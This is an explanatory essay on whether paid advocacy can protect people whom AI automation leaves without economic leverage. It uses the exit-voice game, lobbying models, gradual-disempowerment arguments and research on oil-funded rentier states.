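# Whether funded advocacy can protect people who have lost economic leverage

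## What is economic leverage, and what would funded advocacy have to replace?

Economic leverage is the power to hurt a state or a firm by withholding something it needs, such as work, taxes or purchases. Bus drivers use it when they strike. Most working adults in industrial countries have a little of it, because employers need staff and governments need revenue. Artificial intelligence could take much of it away. If machines did most paid work better and more cheaply than people, a strike would do an employer little harm, and governments would have less reason to care what ordinary households earn. One proposed remedy is for foundations, governments or dedicated funds to pay organizers, lawyers, lobbyists and journalists to advocate for people who could no longer advance their interests by refusing to work.

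Two older ideas help in judging that remedy. *Voice* is any attempt to change a decision by speaking up, whether by petitioning, protesting, lobbying, suing or voting. A parent who complains to the school board about a bus route is using voice. *Exit* means leaving or withdrawing cooperation, as when the same parent moves the child to another school. If the school loses funding with every pupil who leaves, it has a reason to take the complaint seriously before the family goes. A family that has nowhere else to go and brings the school no money must rely on other pressure, perhaps the threat of a lawsuit or the next board election. The *penalty for ignoring* is any loss a state or firm suffers for disregarding a demand.

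*Funded advocacy* is paid, organized work to advance a group's interests. A tenants' association that hires an organizer with a foundation grant is an everyday case, and the foundation is its *sponsor*, the party that pays when the tenants do not. The work takes several forms:

- Organizing recruits members and brings them to meetings, protests and polling stations.
- Lobbying puts requests and information in front of officials, usually in private.
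- Litigation asks a judge to make a state or firm do what the law already requires.
- Publicity, including paid journalism, tells voters, customers or investors about conduct they may dislike.
- Election spending helps friendly candidates and threatens hostile ones.

None of this makes an employer need a worker it has already replaced. The pressure has to come instead from ballots, courts, or *third-party leverage*, in which someone the state or firm depends on pressures it on behalf of people it does not depend on.

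### What states and firms have needed from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that states' need for labour, taxes and soldiers did much to make them responsive to their populations. Economic competition required educated workers, which gave rulers a reason to pay for schools. Collecting taxes depends on widespread voluntary compliance, because no government can coerce every household all the time. States also needed motivated soldiers from the general population, which gave rulers a reason to extend political rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even autocracies in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, and that this helped turn both into democracies after two generations.

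Officials are easy to overlook on this list. Clerks, judges and police officers have some discretion in applying the rules, and they can question or refuse orders. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. If it badly mistreats the part of the population it recruits them from, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others do.

Firms have needed workers and customers. Workers can strike or avoid an industry they disapprove of. Customers can boycott a company or buy from a rival. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US gross domestic product and payments for labour at around 60%.

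Work also spreads influence more evenly than wealth does. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that everyone has one brain and must do its work in person, while people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The paper cites US figures on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything: 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If production came to depend on computing hardware and AI systems instead of workers, the power to withhold what production needs would pass to the few owners of that hardware and those systems.

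### The gradual disempowerment argument about states

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two channels that keep a state roughly in line with what its people want. The explicit channel is elections and public consultation, and the implicit one is the state's dependence on people to fund, staff and defend it. They suspect that the implicit channel may matter more, and argue that AI could end this dependence without anyone intending it.

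Kulveit and colleagues examine three contributions that citizens make. The first is tax revenue. Once AI systems produce much of the output, they also produce much of the revenue, and a government has less reason to develop its people's skills. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. The second is security. AI surveillance could let a government detect unrest before it grows, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives. The third is citizens' part in the legal system, where software that drafts and interprets the rules could make them too intricate for citizens to use without software of their own.

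This could happen without a conspiracy, because governments compete with each other, like cheap administration, and prefer staff who do not form factions or object on grounds of conscience. The resulting state might look good for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and elections would continue. But a government that got little from its citizens would lose little by restricting their liberties, and protests would no longer threaten anything it needed.

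Kulveit and colleagues think that having the state tax AI profits and share them out would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who live on state payments no longer finance the government, so they can no longer offer taxes in exchange for representation. They must also trust the state to make up for the economy's failure to provide for them, just when its reasons for doing so are weakening. They would depend on the government for their income, and it could threaten to stop paying. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the state would have gained economic leverage over the people.

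This point is serious, but dependence on the state makes people powerless only if their votes have also lost their force. Pensioners in many democracies already live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. The argument about redistribution therefore holds only if the argument about elections does too. That depends on how much governments respond to people because of ballots and how much because they need workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the influence of this need is hard to assess because nobody has ever seen it absent. The careers charity 80,000 Hours takes the risk seriously in *Gradual disempowerment* but is very uncertain how likely it is. One of its reasons for doubt is that advanced AI might itself help people handle the problem.

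Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests. This is close to funded advocacy with software in place of staff, and it faces the same difficulty, because even a skilful advocate needs an audience with some reason to listen.

### The intelligence curse and the main objection to it

In *Defining the Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion by looking at incentives. They named the danger after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse government. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that could do more or less any job.

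Drago and Laine argue that firms offer good pay and benefits when they need skilled people who might otherwise leave, and that states fund schools and infrastructure because productive citizens generate revenue. If AI does the work more cheaply, they reason, firms stop hiring. State revenue then comes from AI companies and the businesses that use their products, so spending on ordinary people no longer earns a return. People without wages also can't influence the economy through what they buy. Drago and Laine don't think a preference for human workers is enough to preserve jobs, because parents may well want a human teacher, but somebody still needs a reason to fund the school.

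They also suggest a rough way to tell whether the curse is taking hold, by checking whether corporate taxes' share of state revenue is rising towards oil's share in oil-producing countries. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect the AI curse to be stronger than the oil version because AI does not run out, so governments have no long-run reason to develop other industries.

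The main objection is that incentives do not determine what a society does, because institutions can counteract them. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. In *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, Cabrales and Hauk built a model in which natural resources are associated with less education and skill where political institutions are bad, and with more where they are good. Their comparison of countries fits the model. On this view, a country with honest courts and competitive elections could treat AI as a windfall.

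Drago and Laine concede that cultures and governments have a great deal of inertia, and that an incentive may never lead to the outcome it favours. But they reply that Norway built its institutions before it found oil, that few states resemble it, and that in the long run competition between states favours whatever arrangement is strongest, pleasant or not. They take an example from research on ancient warfare. Scarce bronze let a small chariot-riding elite dominate the battlefield, and when cheaper iron armed whole populations, power spread and economic inequality fell. They conclude that institutional remedies on their own "won't be stable", and they would put more effort into technology that keeps people economically useful.

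Norway is limited evidence for either side because Norwegians never lost their economic leverage. Around 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work. Norway shows that good institutions can manage a windfall while the government still needs its citizens, but not how long those institutions would last if that need disappeared.

### The case for organized voice

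Many people who work on labour policy instead see influence as something that groups build, and attribute workers' weakness largely to a failure to organize and to fund organizing. The US think tank New America takes this position in *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026). It argues that standing, meaning a recognized place in decisions, requires organizing worker and community groups and giving them the resources to take part where decisions are made. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series produced with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, calls for "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI.

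The best-known success is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. According to Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, the writers' union won terms that require studios to disclose their use of AI and forbid them to generate original content with it in place of human writers. More recently, over 50,000 people in Minnesota walked off the job in a union-led protest after federal agents killed two people. More than 60 local executives then called for de-escalation and complained of widespread disruption, according to Futurism's *AI Could Cause Workers to Rise Up Against the Corporations*. This is an example of third-party leverage, because the executives sided with the protesters in asking for something that officials could grant. But in both cases people withheld work that employers needed, so neither shows what organizing can achieve for people whose work nobody needs.

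The campaigns against data centres are a more relevant example. Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*, an opinion article sympathetic to the campaigners, reports that local opposition disrupted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first four months of 2026, with national organizations supplying resources. The article does not separate delays from cancellations. By July, New York's governor had imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest new centres. Residents did this without striking, because developers need permission to build and the officials who can refuse it answer to local voters. People without jobs could also use this route for as long as their votes count.

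Others want the law to give workers a say. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* would require companies with 500 or more employees, which employ over half of the US workforce, to notify and consult workers before introducing AI that affects pay, hours or conditions. Employers would still make the final decision, and only people with jobs would have this right. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who have lost their jobs come into contact with an organization they could join.

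### Three losses that need separating

A person can lack economic leverage, the vote or legal rights and still have one of the others, though writers on this subject often treat the three losses as one. A retired voter has no labour to withhold but can help vote out a government. A foreign worker may pay taxes and be able to strike but have no vote in national elections. A small child neither works nor votes, but a court will still enforce the child's rights.

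While people still have economic leverage, advocates can add to it, and few would doubt that money helps. If people lost their votes and rights along with that leverage, advocates could no longer use elections or courts to put pressure on the government, and would have to rely on outsiders or goodwill. In the difficult case between these, people have become economically dispensable but elections still take place and courts still sit, although the government would now lose less by weakening both. Funded advocacy would then have to use the vote and the law to protect people's livelihoods while also protecting the vote and the law themselves.

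As of late 2026, mass dispensability is hypothetical. In September, Growiec and colleagues wrote that AI could not yet do every economically valuable task better than people. They found its economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, probably because firms adopt new technology slowly and must reorganize before they profit from it. They also cite research finding that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions. Futurism describes one of the harshest periods of layoffs since 2009, and Commonplace points to many companies telling investors that AI will let them shrink their workforces. Both reports are weak evidence that AI is displacing workers, because firms cut jobs for many reasons and an announcement about AI may please shareholders whatever the cause of the cuts. Most workers therefore still have leverage from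 being able to withhold their labour, although Hertel-Fernandez notes that US union membership is at a historic low, which makes it harder for them to do so collectively.

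## Why might a government or firm ignore people it does not need?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) can make a declining firm, school or government improve. Economists had concentrated on exit and political scientists on voice, as Schoppa (2022) recounts in *Taking Voice Seriously*. Hirschman thought that both kinds of pressure mattered and that one could weaken the other. Parents who move their children to private schools stop pressing for better public ones, and officials may welcome having fewer complaints.

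Hirschman mostly had accidental decline in mind. A carmaker whose cars have become unreliable wants to know, so a customer who complains is helping it. People without economic leverage may face the harder problem of a state or firm that knowingly gains from treating them badly. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) rebuilds Hirschman's scheme for that case as a game, which specifies who chooses what, in which order, and what each side ends up with.

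### The exit-voice game

The game starts after a state has taken something from a citizen, perhaps by raising her taxes or restricting a right. The thing is worth 1 to her and 1 to the state. She can respond in three ways:

- She can exit, which means accepting the loss but changing her behaviour to make the best of it. She might move her savings abroad, work less or vote for another party. Exit is worth E to her.
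- She can carry on as before, which is worth 0. Clark and colleagues call this loyalty, but they mean resignation. Hirschman had used the word for an attachment that keeps people inside an organization when they could leave.
- She can use voice, which costs her c in time, money or danger. The state then either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to exit or stay.

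The last quantity, L, is the value to the state of keeping her loyal. It includes the taxes and investment she would otherwise withdraw, and her political support.

| What happens | Citizen gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|
| She exits at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She uses voice and the state gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She uses voice, the state ignores her, she exits | E − c | 1 |
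| She uses voice, the state ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts from the end. Once the state has ignored her, she will leave only if E is greater than 0, in which case Clark and colleagues say she has a credible exit threat. If E is 0 or less, she will stay whatever the state does. The state then gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her.

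If the citizen would leave, the state has to choose between keeping what it took, worth 1, and keeping her, worth L. It gives way only if L is greater than 1. Voice therefore works only when the citizen can leave and the state values keeping her more than what it took.

East Germany shows why both conditions matter. The Berlin Wall left East Germans with no way out, and for decades most of them kept quiet. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave them a way to leave. Mass protests followed, and the government eventually opened the Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the regime had always depended on its citizens but could ignore them while they were trapped. People's silence is therefore poor evidence that their government doesn't need them.

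The game works the same way for a firm, where L is the profit from keeping a worker or customer. If the firm can replace a worker overnight at the same wage, L is close to zero.

### Why paying for voice may not be enough

Suppose exit is worth 0.2 to the citizen and voice costs her 0.3. If L is 2, the state gets 2 by giving way and 1 by ignoring her, so it gives way. She ends up with 0.7, more than the 0.2 she could get by leaving.

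Now suppose that machines do her work and the state can raise its revenue elsewhere, so that L falls to 0.1. Giving way is worth 0.1 to the state, and ignoring her is still worth 1. She expects the state to ignore her, so she leaves at once and gets 0.2. If she complained first and then left, she would get −0.1.

A foundation could reduce c to zero by paying the whole cost of complaining. She would still gain nothing by complaining, because c doesn't appear in the state's payoffs. The state would still choose between 0.1 and 1, and would still ignore her.

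The same subsidy can change the outcome for people the state does need. If L is 2 again and the cost of voice, c, is 0.9, perhaps because complaining means hiring a lawyer, she would net 0.1 by winning and 0.2 by leaving quietly, so she leaves. If a sponsor pays enough to bring c down to 0.3, she speaks up and wins. Funded advocacy therefore does much less for people with no leverage than it can do for people who have leverage but can't afford to use it, such as badly paid workers who would be hard to replace.

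### What if ignoring people were costly?

Protests also harm governments. Clark and colleagues leave this harm out of their basic game because the state bears it whether or not it gives way, so it can't affect the choice. Conceding can't undo the disruption from a march that blocked the city centre yesterday, for example, but the state might concede to avoid another march tomorrow.

Their paper has no term for a cost that falls only on a state that refuses, but it is easy to add one. Call it p, the penalty for ignoring, and subtract it from the state's payoff whenever the state ignores the citizen:

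- If she has a credible exit threat, the state compares L with 1 − p. With L at 0.1, it gives way once p is greater than 0.9.
- If she has no credible exit threat, the state compares L with 1 + L − p. It gives way once p is greater than 1, whatever L is.

Someone whom the state doesn't need and who has nowhere else to go can still win if the state would lose more by ignoring her than it gained by taking from her. The practical question for funded advocacy is whether courts, voters or third parties such as lenders could make that loss, p, large enough.

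The required penalty also depends on how much the state gains from the harm. If a confusing form stops people from claiming a payment and saves the state only 0.05, a penalty slightly above 0.05 is enough even when exit isn't credible. Advocates for people without leverage should therefore find it much easier to win small corrections than a large share of national income.

People who live on state payments could be in a worse position than the original game allows, because Clark and colleagues assume that L is always positive. A government that looked only at its budget might regard such a person as a net cost. If L were −0.2, the government would welcome a threat to leave, and only a penalty above 1.2 would make it give way. The person would be in a stronger position if they couldn't leave.

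In a longer version of the game, Clark and colleagues let the state decide at the start whether to take anything. A state that doesn't need its citizens always takes something, partly because they expect to be ignored and so don't protest. A sponsor could change that by funding protest whatever its chance of success. If the state expected the protest to reduce its payoff by more than 0.9, it would do better to take nothing from a citizen with L at 0.1 and a credible exit. Subsidised voice could therefore deter a harm even though it couldn't reverse one, but only if the state expected a large loss from it.

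Foreign aid can give a third party leverage over a government. Clark and colleagues point out that aid makes a government less dependent on its own citizens but more dependent on its donors. Donors can obtain political reforms if they want them, the government needs their money, and they would actually stop paying if it refused. The research Clark and colleagues cite links aid to democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it, when donors were reluctant to cut off strategic allies. Even after the Cold War, the reforms tended to be shallow. Opposition parties gained a legal right to compete, but incumbents continued to dominate, and reforms often stopped or were reversed when the aid was interrupted. People who rely on an outsider's leverage can therefore expect it to last only as long as the outsider remains interested in them.

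### Does voice really depend on exit?

Clark and colleagues count voting against the government as a form of exit, so the statement "Without exit, voice is powerless" is less bleak than it sounds. In their conclusion, however, they list the ballot among the forms of voice. Dowding and John also treat voting as voice in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, a survey study of local public services.

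A vote that a government might lose counts towards L. Automation could remove the economic part of L but leave this electoral part intact, as long as elections are honest and another party is worth voting for.

Loose definitions have also made Hirschman's ideas hard to test. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of three decades of work on them, called the results "somewhat disappointing" and attributed them to Hirschman's scheme being more complicated than it looks. The game is best read as a check on an argument about incentives, and it does not estimate how often governments listen.

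Bluffing can sometimes help, because a state may not know which citizens could really leave and may give way to some who couldn't. With L at 2, the state does better to give way if it thinks they are more likely than not to leave. But bluffing doesn't help when L is 0.1, because the state would ignore them even if it were certain they would leave.

Citizens also misjudge how much a government values them, and Clark and colleagues suspect that these mistakes explain much of everyday protest and complaint. Powerful people rarely need to speak up, because governments anticipate what they want. The Wallenberg family, for example, reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s while keeping a very low profile. Counting protests or lobbyists' meetings is therefore a bad way to measure power.

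Schoppa has a more fundamental objection to Clark and colleagues' game. It assumes that the citizens have already organized, which he thinks leaves out the most important part of politics. People often organize because they are trapped. In an example he takes from the political scientist Luis Medina, a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water, so everyone has the same reason to protest, and each person who joins makes it easier for the next. Schoppa concludes that governments respond most when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and least in between, when some people leave and those who remain are too few or too resigned to fight.

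He adds that voice provides information. A ruler who doesn't know how much farmers can pay in tax may find out from the first signs of unrest. He cites Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where they could not easily tell how much the land could yield.

Mass unemployment would give millions of people a shared grievance that they could not escape individually, and paid organizers could help them act together. But the dictator in the water example worries about being overthrown, and the rulers who consulted farmers wanted taxes from the next harvest. A government with automated security forces and revenue from AI companies would have less reason to worry about either. Schoppa's argument is more convincing for democracies, where governments need to know what voters are unhappy about. He presents it as a framework that still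 needs careful experiments and observation.

### When money is itself leverage

In the exit-voice game, money spent on complaining changes nothing unless the state needs the people who complain. *Protection For Sale*, Grossman and Helpman's paper on trade policy (1992; final version 1994), models politics differently. Organized interest groups offer politicians contributions that depend on the policy the politicians choose. Politicians care about both the total they collect and the welfare of voters in general.

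Let *a* be the weight politicians put on a dollar of voters' welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A one-dollar gain counts for *a* if it goes to a group without a lobby, and for 1 + *a* if it goes to a group with one, because that group would pay up to a dollar to get it.

Suppose that a policy takes 10 from group B and gives 8 to group A, so that society as a whole loses 2. If only A has a lobby, the politicians' gain from adopting the policy is

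8(1 + a) − 10a = 8 − 2a.

This is positive whenever a is below 4, so the politicians adopt a wasteful policy at B's expense. If both groups have lobbies, the sum becomes

8(1 + a) − 10(1 + a) = −2(1 + a),

which is always negative. The policy fails even if the politicians care about nothing but money.

This can work even if B's members aren't useful to anybody, because they need only something that politicians want, such as money. If they have no income, a sponsor could supply the money.

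Group B still has to pay for protection. If a is 1, group A would offer up to 8 for the policy, and the politicians would treat the loss to voters as equivalent to losing 2, so B has to pay about 6 to stop it. That is better than losing 10, but B only keeps what it already had, and A can propose something similar next year.

In the exit-voice game, a contribution that the state receives only if it gives way would have the same effect as a penalty of the same size. The citizen with L at 0.1 would have to offer more than 0.9 to recover something worth 1, or more than 1 if she had no credible exit. Lawsuits and election campaigns could be better value, because they may harm a government by far more than people spend on them.

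### How much do politicians care about money?

Goldberg and Maggi (1997) estimated the model with US trade barriers from 1983, in an empirical test also titled *Protection for Sale*. The pattern of barriers fitted the model's basic predictions, but the estimated weight politicians put on welfare was 50 to 88 times the weight they put on contributions. At a ratio of 50, politicians would reject any policy that served a lobby if the losses to everyone else exceeded the lobby's gains by more than 2%. They would therefore reject the policy in the example, where losses exceed gains by 25%.

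Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga applied a different method to India and found that the government gave contributions a third of the weight it gave to welfare. This makes *a* about 3, and at that value the policy in the example would pass if only group A had a lobby.

These estimates differ too much to show how much protection people without a lobby can expect. The gap may reflect differences in method as much as differences between governments, and both estimates concern trade, where the losers are mostly consumers and rival industries. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) question the standard way of testing the model, because organized industries might receive protection for reasons unrelated to contributions and the data could look much the same.

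Some of the model's assumptions are also hard to accept. It takes as given which groups have lobbies, but what matters for funded advocacy is whether anyone will organize the losers. It treats a dollar as worth the same to a poor person and a rich one, so hunger and a smaller dividend can count equally. In *Protection for Sale*, a paper on how trade laws pass, Song (2008) objects that the model's lobbies in effect set the agenda and each make an offer for every possible policy. Real legislatures have committees, vetoes and votes, which give advocates more places to block a bill than the model allows.

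The weight *a* that politicians place on voters' welfare may change. If they value that welfare partly because they want to be re-elected, *a* will fall when elections become less competitive. If they also value it because healthy, educated workers bring in revenue, automation will lower *a*. An estimate from the United States in 1983 can't show how large *a* would be after these changes.

### Officials who act from conviction

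Officials also act on their beliefs about what is right, and both models can account for this. In one model, a minister who would be ashamed to ignore a group of poor citizens treats that shame as a penalty, and she responds to them if it outweighs the gain from ignoring them. In Grossman and Helpman's model, she would put a high weight on welfare. But neither model explains where her conviction comes from or whether her successor will share it.

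If officials care about people they do not need, funded advocacy can work in a way that the exit-voice game leaves out. In the game, the state knows what it has done and wants to keep what it gained. A real official may not know that a new rule has cut off disabled people's payments, and may be appalled to find out. An organization that documents the problem and gets a meeting with her could get it fixed without threatening anyone.

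Such problems would probably become more common if governments stopped needing most people, because governments would have less reason to keep track of how those people were doing. Funding investigations and complaints would then be worthwhile even if it gave people no leverage.

Goodwill is risky to rely on for anything expensive. An official can sincerely believe that generous payments make people idle, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition between states also applies, since a government that spends heavily on people who bring it nothing may fall behind one that doesn't. Goodwill is most likely to hold when helping costs little, but in those cases a small penalty for not helping would also have been enough.

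### Would automation undermine democracy itself?

The argument so far assumes that people keep their votes after losing their economic leverage. Garfinkel doubts that this would last (*Is democracy a fad?*, 2021). He notes that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Trends of that length have often reversed. For example, democracy in ancient Greece lasted a few centuries, and European witch-hunting about two.

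He then uses a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. They argue that elites resist democracy because it means giving up power, and accept it when they fear voters less or fear revolt more. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could divide up their estates. Industrialists had less reason to fear them, because factories are harder to divide, factory owners can threaten to build elsewhere, and industrialists benefit from the schools that voters demand. Refusing reform also became more dangerous as workers crowded into cities and armies came to rely on mass recruitment.

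Garfinkel argues that full automation would undo both changes. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects strikes, protests and refusals to fight to lose their force. He adds that elites would have more to lose from democracy, because most people might live on welfare payments and demand more redistribution, and meeting those demands would no longer produce a better workforce. In the exit-voice game, this would lower both L and p and raise what the elite gains by taking power from everyone else. Paying for more voice would not offset these changes unless it restored some penalty for ignoring people.

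Garfinkel estimated a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy than today. He bases most of his confidence on how rare democracy has been, and thinks that also considering the economic theories makes the picture less clear. Those theories are hard to confirm, and Acemoglu and Robinson's leaves out culture.

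The historical argument is also incomplete, because examples of trends that reversed don't show how often trends reverse. Garfinkel himself mentions the spread of Christianity and Islam, which has not reversed after many centuries. And a theory of why elites accept democracy doesn't explain when they could abolish it. To abolish it, an elite would have to overcome courts, parties and habits that did not exist when elites first accepted democracy, although it is uncertain whether these would hold if the public had no economic leverage.

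Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, argues that AI's current direction could lead to excessive automation and damage democratic debate. He attributes these harms to companies and governments developing and using AI in ways that strengthen them against workers and citizens, so he does not treat workers' loss of bargaining power as an inevitable result of AI. He wants regulation and public policy to redirect research, and doubts that more competition between AI companies would be enough. In 2021 he saw no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or large, but wanted people to understand them before they became hard to reverse.

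In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that steering AI towards work that complements people had "been my bugbear for almost two decades". His research with the economist Pascual Restrepo examines whether new technology replaces workers or creates new tasks that make them more valuable. A policy that favoured technology that creates such tasks would keep L high, so people would need a sponsor less to create a penalty on their behalf.

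Employers save on wages by replacing people, and a government would have to choose to counter that incentive. Workers can press harder for such a policy while employers still need them, so advocates who want it would do better to spend their money early, when it adds to workers' existing leverage.

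## Do governments that live on oil instead of taxes stop listening?

Every government so far has needed its people, but some could function without taxing them. A rentier state such as Saudi Arabia can pay its soldiers and officials from oil revenue even if ordinary people earn little that it could tax. Researchers have spent decades comparing such states with countries that have no oil. These comparisons are the closest existing test of what might happen if AI companies, instead of workers, supplied most public revenue.

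Researchers have proposed three main ways in which oil could make a government less answerable. First, a ruler with oil money does not need to offer people a say in return for their taxes. Second, oil money can buy support by paying for cheap fuel, public jobs and housing without high taxes. Third, it can pay for repression, through a larger police force or army salaries generous enough to keep soldiers loyal in an uprising.

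In the exit-voice game, losing the tax bargain lowers L, the value to the state of keeping a citizen loyal, and repression lowers p, the penalty for ignoring her. But a ruler who buys support to keep people quiet must think they could hurt him if he didn't.

### Oil and the survival of dictatorships

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed more than a decade of this research and concluded that oil helps dictatorships last. Among 104 countries that were dictatorships in 1960 or when they later became independent, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic by 2008. Countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies from 1960 to 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely.

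Ross's explanation for the change is that oil did little for dictators until they controlled the revenue. During the 1970s, most oil-rich developing countries nationalized their oil industries, and their governments began to collect income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

A correlation like this could mislead, because many of the richest oil states are in the Middle East and North Africa and might have had authoritarian governments anyway. Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries from 1800 to 2006. They did not find that a rise in a country's oil income led to a fall in its level of democracy.

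Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the link appears in the same data when the years after 1980 are analyzed separately. Wright and colleagues (2015) also found that oil deterred moves to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They showed that a critical part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 dictatorships, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. Both replies distinguish a high level of oil income, which goes with lasting dictatorship, from a short-term rise, which has no consistent effect. Ross suggests that a ruler may need several good years to set up a system of subsidies and save enough to survive a bad year.

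Ross also cites evidence that companies explore less and extract oil more slowly in undemocratic and violent countries. This counters the worry that oil and dictatorship are linked because dictators pump more oil, and it would make the link look weaker than it is. The replies to these objections are convincing for dictatorships since 1980, although that is a short period and few countries have very large amounts of oil.

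Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced, whereas the theory concerns how much money its government received. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, used a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from resource revenue. In every statistical model they tried, governments that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic, and most of these results were statistically significant. When they examined the two kinds of revenue separately, more non-tax revenue was consistently associated with less democracy, but more tax revenue was only sometimes associated with more democracy. They attribute this mixed result to the complexity of the relationship between tax and democracy. The difference also suggests that oil money may strengthen rulers more reliably than paying tax strengthens citizens.

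### Do oil governments neglect people or buy them off?

If governments neglected everyone they didn't need, people in oil states would be poor. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is a paper that proposes taxes on AI use. It compares AI economies with rentier states and claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in "abject poverty". This is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia, which Ross describes as far richer than it would be without oil.

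Morrison, in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, found that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spend more on health, education, housing and welfare. He defines non-tax revenue as all government spending beyond what is collected in taxes, so it includes foreign aid and borrowing as well as the profits of state oil companies. In his data, it covered an average of 27% of government spending. He argues that dictators fear revolt by the poor and spend this money to prevent it. The spending protects their rule and makes many people better off without giving them any say in government.

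Morrison's estimates, which cover 1973 to 2001, also suggest that non-tax revenue protects democracies. If a country falls from the 90th percentile of non-tax revenue to the 10th, the estimated chance that its regime changes rises by 132% for a fairly firm dictatorship and by 1,171% for a fairly firm democracy. Firm democracies seldom collapse, so even the larger increase leaves the risk low. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would become about 1 in 80. The 1,171% figure also depends heavily on the method, and falls to 537% once Morrison allows for the instability of regimes between democracy and dictatorship.

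Morrison thinks non-tax revenue helps democracies because the main threat to them comes from rich people who resent being taxed. Governments with other sources of revenue tax the rich less, and he found that democracies with more non-tax revenue collected less from taxes on income and profits. Other researchers disagree. Some find that oil does nothing to stabilize democracies, and others find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers poorer ones. Prichard and colleagues also say the revenue data Morrison used are incomplete and often inaccurate.

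### Does paying tax make people demand more?

Comparisons between countries cannot show whether oil states are less democratic because their citizens demand less or because oil money lets their rulers refuse. Experiments can test whether people demand more when they are taxed. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) reports the most realistic one, conducted with a property tax campaign in a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Officials collected the tax only in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government.

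Paler's experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia (2013) was more artificial. Some villagers went through a simulated tax payment, while others learned about a windfall. The simulated tax, but not the windfall, made villagers more willing to monitor officials. However, *Accountability and taxation* (Sjursen 2023) reports that the tax had no significant effect on what villagers did.

Sjursen, of the Chr. Michelsen Institute, a Norwegian development research centre, ran her own experiment as an online two-player game. A "leader" has $2 and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter increases the pool by half and splits it equally between the leader and a "citizen". A leader who keeps everything has $2 and leaves the citizen nothing. If the leader puts everything in, both get $1.50. The citizen can spend 5 cents to take 50 cents from the leader, just enough to cancel the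 gain from keeping everything.

In one version, the $2 came from a tax on money that the players had earned by sorting pictures. In another, it was a windfall that went straight to the leader. Citizens were 0.19 standard deviations more willing to punish the leader in the tax version, a small effect. Sjursen found that neither earning the money nor holding it first had a significant effect by itself. Her game gives citizens an easy and certain way to punish a leader, which many people in oil states don't have. It therefore measures whether people would use such a penalty if they had one.

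De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments on representative samples of people in Ghana and Uganda, and found that people demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes (*Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, 2019). They suggest this is because people may barely notice taxes that shops include in their prices, and may already feel that oil and aid money belongs to them.

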